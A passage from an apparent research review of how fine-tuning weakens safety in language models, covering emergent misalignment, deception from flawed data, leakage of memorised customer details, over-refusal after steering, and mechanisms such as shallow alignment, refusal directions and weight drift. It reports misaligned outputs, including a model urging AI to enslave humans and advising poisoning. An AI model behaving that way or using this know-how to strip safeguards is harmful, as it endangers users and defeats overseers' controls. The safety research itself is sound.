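| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

On harmful requests, the average score rose slightly in two of the four groups and fell in the other two. As in the medical comparison, some individual models changed much more than the averages. Among the derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, a coding model scored 13.5 points lower than the original on harmful requests, while a model for calling other software scored 18.5 points higher. The second model's score on harmless requests fell by 29.7 points, so much of its apparent safety gain probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

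These averages are weak evidence about accidental drift, because Han and Takahashi deliberately included unsafe models. The makers of at least six of the 20 had removed safeguards on purpose or trained on harmful data. A seventh model, in the Llama-3.2-1B group, is the raw pretrained version, which never had the safety training given to the model it is compared with.

The same group also shows how easily a comparison can use the wrong original. Han and Takahashi measured how much one weight matrix in each derivative differed from that of the safety-trained Llama. The difference was 18.3% for the raw pretrained model and for two of the fine-tuned models, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, but only 0.9% to 3.8% for the other five. The most likely explanation is that the makers of those two started from the raw model. If so, those two models never had Meta's safety training for fine-tuning to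 remove.

The average loss on harmful requests in this group is 4.9 points, but it falls to 0.6 without the raw model, the two that probably descend from it, and the one whose maker removed its refusals. Of the four remaining models, an instruction-following model called Vikhr improved by 6.2 points, and another, built for calling software, got worse by 5.7.

These figures are uncertain. Three judge models voted on each answer, and in a check on answers from repaired versions of the models, all three agreed 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. A difference of a few points between two models in this study could easily come from the judging.

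### Why the results are compatible

The two medical studies have no pair of models in common, which may explain why one found as many improvements as losses and the other found only losses. Nakao and Takemoto did not test II-Medical, and Liu and colleagues did not compare MedGemma with its original. The studies might have reached different results even on the same pair, because one tested whether a model obeys a single command to a robot and the other tested whether it gives way over three turns of conversation. Khan and colleagues found that tests disagreed in this way in a much larger group of models.

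Individual models can change a lot even when the average change is close to zero. The 14 medical pairs showed a small average improvement because some models got better while others got worse. A hospital uses one model, so its patients are exposed to that model's behaviour regardless of the average.

The contrast with the controlled experiments is harder to explain. Nearly all the models that Seth and colleagues trained became less safe, whereas only half of the published medical models did worse than their originals as robot controllers. Both the tests and the training differed. The maker of a published model may have added safety examples, used several stages of training, or tried several versions and released the best. The experiments show what harmless data tends to do when nobody takes precautions, while a published model shows the combined effect of the data and everything else its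 maker did. Because "medical fine-tuning" covers many different procedures, a firm can infer very little about a model's safety from knowing only that it is medical.

### What published models reveal about private ones

Most models that firms fine-tune for their own use never appear on Hugging Face, and those that do are not a random sample. A maker who expects outsiders to test a model has a reason to check it first and may never release the failures, which would make published models look safer than private ones. But a hospital or a bank has legal duties and a reputation to protect, and may test its private model more carefully than a hobbyist who publishes one. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

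A private model may also have a narrower job than the published medical models, which are usually general assistants for medical questions. If it only sorts referral letters, for example, its users may have little opportunity to ask it anything harmful.

The comparisons include no closed models fine-tuned through a hosted service, because the customers who fine-tune them have no weights to publish. In the robot study, closed models had much lower violation rates than open-weight ones, but the study did not include fine-tuned versions of the closed models, so it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain after fine-tuning.

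There is hardly any evidence of this kind for some sectors. Of these four studies, only Khan and colleagues' includes legal models, and none covers models for finance or customer service. A firm in those sectors can still compare its own model with the original. It knows which original model and data it used, which outside researchers often have to guess.

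## What flawed or confidential company data does to a model

Unlike the public datasets used in most of the controlled experiments, a firm's own records may include uncorrected bad advice, and they usually include names, account numbers and other details that customers gave in confidence. Training on bad examples can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover, and the model can reveal confidential details to the wrong person.

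### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad material from a narrow area behaves harmfully on unrelated questions. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues discovered it by accident and published the finding in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an unlabelled security flaw.

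The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers like these 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

The team's comparison runs show that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported no misalignment after training on secure code, and practically none when the user in each example had asked for insecure code and given a reason. The misalignment apparently arose because the assistant in the training examples gave a beginner dangerous code without a warning. The misaligned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a firm that tested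 only the refusal rate could miss the problem.

Evans's tentative explanation is that making the model slightly more malicious lowers the loss on every training example, because a malicious assistant would often hide a flaw in its code and a helpful one rarely would. Becoming malicious only when writing code would be enough to fit the data, but the data contains no examples that train the model to behave well elsewhere.

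In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found support for this inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns. One pattern, normally active on text by morally dubious characters, became more active after training on bad examples. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. The model had probably learned to imitate such characters from its pretraining text, and the bad examples made it more likely to do so.

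### Bad medical, financial and legal advice

Fine-tuning on bad advice tends to damage a model more than fine-tuning on bad code. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with three answers to each question, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. Models became misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer, but not when trained on the correct ones. The obviously wrong answers, which included telling people never to see a doctor, did slightly less harm than the subtly wrong ones, which a reviewer is more likely to overlook.

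Flawed data can also misalign smaller open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields. The dataset's creators had already removed every answer that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, so data can pass content screening and still shift a model's behaviour.

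### The share of flawed data needed

In most of these experiments, every training answer was bad. Firms are more likely to have a few bad answers among many good ones, and estimates of how many bad answers it takes to cause problems differ widely.

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75%. An internal pattern linked to malicious characters was already more active at 5%, when the models still passed every behavioural test.

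Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with code, finance, health and legal data. Misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal answers were wrong, and mixed coding data had no such effect. In their results section, they call the effect of 10–25% wrong data insignificant, but in their conclusion they describe a dramatic loss of performance and safety at 10%. For misalignment, their plotted results support the results section's account.

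Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report effects from a much lower share of bad data in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed wrong medical answers into a general instruction dataset and measured honesty by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as fact. With 1% wrong answers, the honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the original models. But on their second test, Llama deceived less often with 5% wrong answers (21.1%) than with none (25.7%). A small share of bad data may well affect honesty, but these results are a poor basis for a safety limit because the effect changed direction between tests.

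### Replications and failures to replicate

Several teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its strength depends heavily on the model. The widest comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets known to cause the effect. It scores eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and leaves out questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, the shift is

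Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design means that LoRA leaves part of most layers untouched, which may have limited what the training could change.

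Training on insecure code, the material that started this research, produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models. The broader test still showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate that Vetter and colleagues used, which may partly explain the lack of misaligned answers.

Model size is another likely reason. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of misalignment in 13 models trained on insecure code. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and close to zero in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation, which would explain why Domingues and colleagues saw no clear trend in models of 4 to 70 billion. Insecure code therefore seems to pose little risk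 to a firm that fine-tunes a small model, but the results for medical and legal advice show that small size does not protect against bad data in general.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) question what the misalignment rates mean in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, and the judge model still marked 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. Another team had measured 4.0% after training on bad code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence of harm from bad data unless the researchers also trained a comparison model on good data. Vetter and colleagues trained such a model, and their rates of 17% to 35% are well above this level.

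Differences in answer length can also distort the results of fine-tuning experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. Bad advice misaligned the model, just 40 good examples seemed to reverse this, and a second round of bad advice then had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice still misaligned the model, in the second round as well as the first.

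### How likely company records are to cause it

No study appears to have measured how often ordinary company archives cause emergent misalignment, so any estimate is an inference. A strong effect seems unlikely from records written by staff. In the more reliable experiments, the effect appeared only when at least a quarter of the answers were wrong, and customers would probably complain about a helpdesk with that error rate. Honest mistakes also follow no single pattern, whereas the experimental datasets consistently showed an assistant harming the person it was supposed to help.

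Whether a person or a language model wrote the data may also matter. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which supervised fine-tuning on human-written text produced clear emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned on web documents about villains and domination, at most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate was incoherent 32% of the time. When they used questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% and the answers mostly stayed coherent. This is only indirect evidence about company records, since web pages differ from text such as customer-service replies. Wang and colleagues saw some misaligned answers after training on harmless human-written data, but only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

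The risk is probably higher for a firm that trains on answers written by a language model without checking them, because researchers made most of the harmful datasets this way. Sales scripts that routinely mislead customers are another plausible source of risk. In either case, the firm should first expect the more ordinary problem of a model that gives wrong answers in the firm's field because it was trained on wrong answers.

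### How a model memorises records

Memorisation means that the model's weights hold specific training text in a form the model can reproduce. It follows directly from the training objective. If an example ends with a customer's phone number, the loss falls as the model gives those exact digits a higher probability after the preceding words. A later user who happens to write something similar may then get the real number.

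A fine-tuned model is more likely to reveal confidential details that are repeated in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had preceded each detail and checked whether the detail appeared in the output. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B output at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions. VaultGemma-1B, which Google had pretrained with a privacy technique, never reached it.

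In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 real discharge summaries from a German hospital to write follow-up plans. The names appeared only in the input, so the models never had to produce them. Given the text just before a name, Llama-3.2-3B supplied the right one six times before fine-tuning and six times after. But it produced a name from the records, correct or not, 4,803 times after fine-tuning, up from 945. Many of these may be common names that a model could guess. Fine-tuning clearly made the model more likely to produce names from the hospital's files, but this test offers little evidence that it could match them to the right documents.

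Repetition also predicted leakage poorly in the hospital data, explaining less than 24% of the variation between names. This could be because the hospital names recurred in different letters and were irrelevant to the task, whereas Noor and colleagues repeated identical examples and trained the model to output the private detail.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations used for fine-tuning. They found that even limited knowledge of someone's circumstances made it substantially easier to recover details such as a date of birth from the model. This matters for a clinic or law firm because a client's relatives, employer or opponent in court may have such knowledge.

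These experiments concern personal details, but the mechanism isn't specific to them. A model should memorise a pricing formula that appears in thousands of quotations at least as easily as a phone number, although none of these studies tested trade secrets.

### Real booking-support messages

The study closest to an ordinary business deployment is Choudhari and Singh's *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They fine-tuned open-weight chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. They used three versions of the data: one with personal data, one without, and one with personal data but the conversation roles swapped.

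The original models gave strong refusals to an average of 42.6% of adversarial harmful requests in a test set, but after fine-tuning the figure fell to single digits. Refusals fell most when the training set contained personal data. Those models also produced harmful answers that leaked personal data at double-digit percentage rates, so a user who asked for something dangerous could also receive another customer's details. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore the refusals.

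Choudhari and Singh also asked the models philosophical questions from research on emergent misalignment. The models often steered their answers back to booking, and those trained on personal data disclosed identifiers unrelated to the question. The abstract describes these faults but not the hostility that GPT-4o showed after fine-tuning on insecure code, which fits the inference that ordinary support records seldom make a model malicious.

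The researchers conclude that firms should treat the thorough removal of personal data as a safety measure as well as a legal duty. Their result supports this as a way to reduce leakage. Removal is less likely to preserve the model's refusals, since training on harmless booking messages can weaken those too, as harmless data did in the controlled experiments.

### Leaks of information the model has not memorised

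An assistant can also disclose private information that it receives while working, such as a customer's file or earlier conversations. Avoiding this requires judgement about who should see what, which fine-tuning can weaken. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models on 3,000 examples from real customer-support conversations, then tested both on 493 scenarios that required deciding whether sharing a detail was appropriate. Relative to the original models, accuracy fell by 17.1% in GPT-4o mini and 18.9% in GPT-4.1 mini. Training on school maths lowered accuracy by only 1.7%.

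Results on a standard test of harmful behaviour changed by no more than 2% after the same customer-support training, so the firm would not have found the privacy problem with this test. A further experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests a cause. They wrote two sets of equally useful answers for an office assistant, one in which it used emails and files without asking and one in which it asked for permission first. Accuracy on the privacy scenarios fell by 70.2% on average after training on the first set and by less than 1.5% after the second. Removing names from the training data would probably not prevent this kind of leak, because the model learns a habit of sharing information rather than particular records.

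### De-identification and deduplication

De-identification removes personal details from the data or replaces them with placeholders before training. A model cannot memorise a phone number that has been removed from its training data, but it could still memorise one that the detection missed. OpenAI (2026) reports that its Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, catches about 98% of it on a public benchmark. At that rate, a dataset with 100,000 personal details would still contain about 2,000 after filtering. On another dataset, the filter missed more because some account numbers were in unusual formats, which suggests that a firm should test such a tool on a sample of its own records.

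Removing names and numbers does not always make a person anonymous, because a rare illness, a small town and an age may together identify a patient. A tool that detects personal details is also not designed to flag a confidential recipe or discount rule, so someone who knows the business has to look for those.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. Reducing ten copies of a phone number to one makes the model much less likely to memorise it. Deduplication gives less protection to a patient whose name appears in 30 different letters, since no two of those letters are duplicates.

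### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and let A be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means training would be almost as likely to produce the same model without any given example, so the model can reveal little about that example. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001. To provide this guarantee, the training program computes each example's change to the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size (clipping), and adds random noise to the total.

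Noor and colleagues trained their four models this way with ε = 5 and recovered none of the planted details, even those that appeared 50 times. Clipping without noise was less reliable. With clipping alone, the number of copies needed to expose half the details rose from 10 to 50 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-2B, but did not change in Gemma-3-1B.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result. The planted details stayed hidden under the attacks the researchers tried, but a better attack might recover some. With ε = 5, one example can still make a given outcome about 148 times more likely (e⁵). The guarantee also covers one example at a time, so for a detail in 50 examples the standard bound rises to ε = 250, which gives practically no protection. Deduplication therefore remains useful alongside differential privacy.

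Differential privacy can reduce accuracy because clipping and noise suppress what a model would learn from only a few examples. That may include the unusual cases for which a firm wanted a specialised model. Noor and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy varied between models. In the hospital experiment, differential privacy cut the output of names from the records by more than 60%, but Szep and colleagues found the training unstable. It often needed larger batches and more time, results differed substantially between runs, and some of the models produced repetitive text.

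## Studies of why harmless training weakens safety behaviour

Errors and private details in the data explain some of the damage from fine-tuning, but clean data can also weaken a model's refusals, even though nothing in it teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have looked for the cause in how models begin their answers, their internal activity, the training examples, and how the weights change over the course of training.

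### Safety training in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that most refusals open with the same few words. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An early Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". A language model tends to continue as it has begun, so these openings largely determine the rest of the answer. The raw pretrained version of Llama-2 carried out 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its answers were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

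To find out where safety training had changed the models, they compared each one with its raw pretrained version at every position in a set of harmful answers. At each position, both versions give a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

Dₖ = Σ P(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [P(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / Q(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

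Here P is the safety-trained model, Q is the raw one, x is the request, the y's are the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. In both Llama and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Safety training therefore does little to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

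They trace this shallowness to how developers train models. People who write example answers seldom start to comply and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead score the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the later words that would earn a penalty. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason: a model's tendency to continue as it began makes the gradients small at later tokens. Gradients determine how training changes each weight, so nearly all the learning happens at the start of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) shows that shallowness is avoidable. Its safety training, which is for models that reason before they answer, keeps the divergence high throughout the response.

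Harmless data can disturb these first tokens because safety-trained models also have a habitual opening for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a firm's examples usually go straight to the answer. At each position, training raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor would be 0.999 for a first token with a probability of 0.001, but only 0.1 for a later token with a probability of 0.9. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on dialogue summaries and on database queries, the gradients were much larger at the first tokens. They suggest that these large changes also alter the openings of refusals.

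Most of the rise in harmful compliance came in the first ten training steps, which supports them. Training on the summaries for more than 600 steps raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 25.5%, but it had already reached 22.1% after ten steps. With the database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. In a separate comparison, training began with very small changes to the weights and increased them over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up. Harmful compliance after training on the summaries was 3.8% with warm-up and 23.4% without it, and the model summarised just as well.

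This account leaves some results unexplained. Gemma's refusals were just as formulaic and its safety training just as shallow, yet its harmful compliance rate started at 1.8% and stayed at or below 2.9% after training on each of three harmless tasks. This may be because Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate. But Llama's rate also rose only to 3.3% after training on maths problems, even though the worked answers presumably skip the polite opening too.

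### Refusal as a direction in the model's activations

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the space of these numbers. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, calculate it as a difference between two averages:

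r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

They used 128 prompts of each kind and repeated the calculation for many layers and token positions. They then kept the direction that affected behaviour most. The model refused harmless requests when they added this direction and refused fewer harmful ones when they removed it.

The researchers applied this to five published models for medicine, law and finance, fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. In all five, the best direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model, but the original model's direction still worked. The medical Llama complied with 31% of harmful requests that included text designed to get past refusals. Strengthening the original model's direction reduced this to 4%, while strengthening the direction calculated from the medical model reduced it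 only to 25%.

Chhabra and colleagues also looked for where the refusal signal weakens. At the layer they examined, the medical model separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly than the original did, and the layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller. Almost all of that loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. Fine-tuning seems to have left much of the refusal mechanism in place but made harmful requests less likely to trigger it.

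If restoring a fine-tuned model's refusal direction makes it safer, that is only weak evidence that fine-tuning had weakened the direction, because pushing almost any model towards refusal will make it refuse more. *Lost in Refusal* fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Adding back the original model's refusal direction cut the share of Korean answers that a judge model flagged as unsafe from 21.2% to 1.2%, but the model then refused 25% of a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Chhabra and colleagues used a more selective method and saw refusals of harmless instructions rise by at most 1.3 percentage points, but they tested ordinary instructions, which a model is less likely to mistake for harmful ones.

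The refusal direction also doesn't explain why Tiny Aya's safety results differed between Korean and English. Fine-tuning moved prompts in both languages almost the same distance along that direction, but flagged answers rose by 12.7 points in Korean, with no detected change in English.

### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for examples that change a model in the same way as harmful ones. Suppose the model takes one training step on a harmless example z. The effect on its loss for a harmful example z′ is roughly

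loss on z′ before − loss on z′ after ≈ η · g(z) · g(z′)

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient from each example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely.

He and colleagues scored each example in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient for ten harmful answers, minus how closely it matched the average for safe answers to the same requests. They also tried a simpler score, the similarity between the model's internal representations of the harmless and harmful examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The original model had complied with none of them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the fine-tuned model complied with, averaged over five runs.

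| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples produced a rate of 65.8%, no higher than the rate from the selected Alpaca examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems. Harmful instructions are often written as numbered steps, so the model may be learning to give that kind of answer whatever the request.

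Similarity to harmful data alone does not identify which harmless examples most weaken safety. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, training on the least similar led to 53.1% compliance with harmful requests, compared with 46.6% for the most similar. The ranking worked only after they also subtracted similarity to safe answers, and they do not know what else the simpler score was measuring.

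The firm's data may also resemble the data the developer used for safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Lei Hsiung and colleagues as evidence that such similarity can lead fine-tuning to override safety training. But *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hsiung's team as showing that ordinary measures predict a task's effect on safety poorly. A firm could rarely check for this similarity, since developers seldom publish their safety data.

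### Drift during training

Most studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues, a team at Northeastern University in Shenyang, followed the weights throughout. They first trained one copy of each model on harmful answers and another on further safety data. The change in weights from the starting model to the first copy gave them a "danger direction", and the change to the second gave them a "safety direction". They then fine-tuned the starting model on harmless data and measured how far it had moved along each one:

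p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

where θ₀ is the starting weights, θₜ is the weights at step t, and V is either direction.

Three models trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca moved steadily along the danger direction, while their movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or became slightly negative. Increasing the Alpaca set for Qwen3-8B from 3,000 to 50,000 examples raised the final distance along the danger direction from about 8 to 12 and lowered an automatic safety score from 3.8 to −0.3 (higher is safer).

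Safety declined unevenly as the weights moved away from their starting point. During training on Dolly, Qwen3-8B's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 over the first 6 units of distance. It then fell below 1, even though the weights were now moving more slowly. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a model keeps most of its safety behaviour under moderate drift but loses it once the weights leave a safe region around the starting point. Llama-2 behaved similarly, but Llama-3.1-8B's safety declined more evenly during training on Alpaca.

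The comparison between the two directions is uneven because Wang and colleagues obtained the danger direction by supervised fine-tuning, which they also used for the harmless data, but obtained the safety direction by training on preferences between answers. Some of the movement towards danger could therefore come from the training method rather than anything harmful. The measurements also do not explain why harmless examples push the weights that way.

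### The geometric argument

Springer and colleagues explain the weakening without assuming that harmless data resembles harmful data. Earlier experiments suggest that safety depends on only a small part of a model's weights. A model with billions of weights can change in billions of independent directions, so training on an unrelated task should hardly ever affect the few directions that matter for safety. Their argument for why such training affects them anyway has five steps.

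1. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the loss of safety is about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. "Loss of safety" here means the fall in the log-probability of the model's original safe answers. F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly those answers respond to a change in each direction.
2. F is large in a few directions and close to zero in the rest. Moving a distance s into the sensitive directions costs an amount of safety proportional to at least λs², where λ is the smallest of the large values.
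3. Training on an unrelated task starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so at first it does practically no harm.
4. The path then bends. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by about −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg, where g is the gradient of the firm's training loss at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has almost no part in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. If its size is γ, the distance moved into those directions grows in proportion to γt².
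5. Putting this distance into step 2 gives a loss of safety that grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴.

Early in training, doubling the training time would therefore multiply the harm by 16. Springer and colleagues call the breakdown inevitable, but their proof applies only if steps 3 and 4 hold for the model and task in question. The proof also treats training as a smooth path and covers only the start of training. They confirmed the pattern in step 2 on 100 safe answers. They did not measure the bending in step 4 because it would take too much computing power, so the central part of the argument is untested.

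The researchers could measure how much the weight change after fine-tuning overlapped with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, some harmless and some containing bad advice or openly harmful answers. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was mostly larger for the datasets that did more damage. With LoRA, there was no such clear relationship, so the measure is less useful to the many firms that train this way.

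The harmless datasets themselves had very different effects on the two models. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
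| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of their LoRA runs on Llama left it unchanged. Maths was the most damaging of the three datasets for Qwen but the least damaging for Llama when Llama was fully fine-tuned. This difference may help explain why earlier experiments with maths data gave conflicting results.

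### Random changes of the same size

Springer and colleagues' mathematics suggests that a large change to a model's weights does not necessarily damage safety. If d of the model's n directions matter for safety, only about d/n of a random change's squared length lies in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 3 billion, that is one part in 3 million.

*Lost in Refusal* tested whether the size of the change made by fine-tuning could explain the harm. It compared the fine-tuning of Tiny Aya with two random changes that matched it in size in every part of the model. Fine-tuning raised the share of flagged Korean answers by 14.1 points in that run, while the random changes moved it by +0.3 and −0.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The direction of the change must therefore matter, and fine-tuning evidently moves the model in a harmful direction.

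The control covers only one fine-tuned model and two random draws. The random changes also did not lower the model's performance on ordinary tasks, whereas fine-tuning lowered it by 0.38 on a seven-point scale. General damage from fine-tuning could therefore still explain some of the unsafe answers.

The same team also applied the fine-tuning change at reduced strength. At a quarter, half and three-quarters of full strength, flagged Korean answers rose by 3.8, 5.5 and 9.3 points. If harm grew with the square of the distance, as in step 2 of the geometric argument, the rises would have been about 0.9, 3.5 and 7.9 points. This is at most a hint that harm sets in sooner than the argument implies, because the margins of error are several points wide and flagged answers are only a stand-in for the quantity in the theory.

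### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these accounts probably describe the same change from different angles. Chhabra and colleagues found that the original model's refusal direction distinguished harmful prompts best at the last token of the prompt, where the model generates the first word of its answer. He and colleagues calculated their gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer because those were the most informative. Both findings fit the idea that safety depends heavily on how an answer begins. A weaker refusal signal at that point could also result from drift in the weights.

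The accounts disagree about when the damage occurs. Qi and colleagues saw nearly all of it within ten steps, but in Wang and colleagues' drift measurements on Qwen3-8B, most of it came after the weights had already moved a long way. Wang and colleagues chose a low learning rate to get smooth paths. Qi and colleagues used a rate four times as high, so their first ten steps may have covered most of the same distance.

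Springer and colleagues' claim that training is harmless at first is harder to reconcile with the other findings. The large gradients at the first tokens, the harmless examples whose gradients match harmful ones, and the early movement along the danger direction suggest that some harmless data pushes the model towards unsafe behaviour from the first step. Springer and colleagues allow for such cases, in which harm would grow with the square of training time, but they regard delayed harm as the main puzzle. Both immediate and delayed harm could occur, depending on the data.

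They also argue that better data filtering cannot solve the problem. But when Wang and colleagues divided the harmless Alpaca dataset into groups by estimated risk, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 65.8% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest group and 0.4% after training on the safest. Choosing the data can evidently prevent a great deal of harm, even if it does not remove the underlying weakness.

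### Predicting drift before training

A firm can't use most of these explanations to predict how much safety it will lose. Chhabra and colleagues measured the weakened refusal signal in already fine-tuned models. Springer and colleagues present their overlap measure as a way to assess risk beforehand, but calculating it also requires the fine-tuned weights. A firm could check what probability the original model assigns to the first words of the firm's training answers, which would take little compute, but Qi and colleagues did not test this as a predictor.

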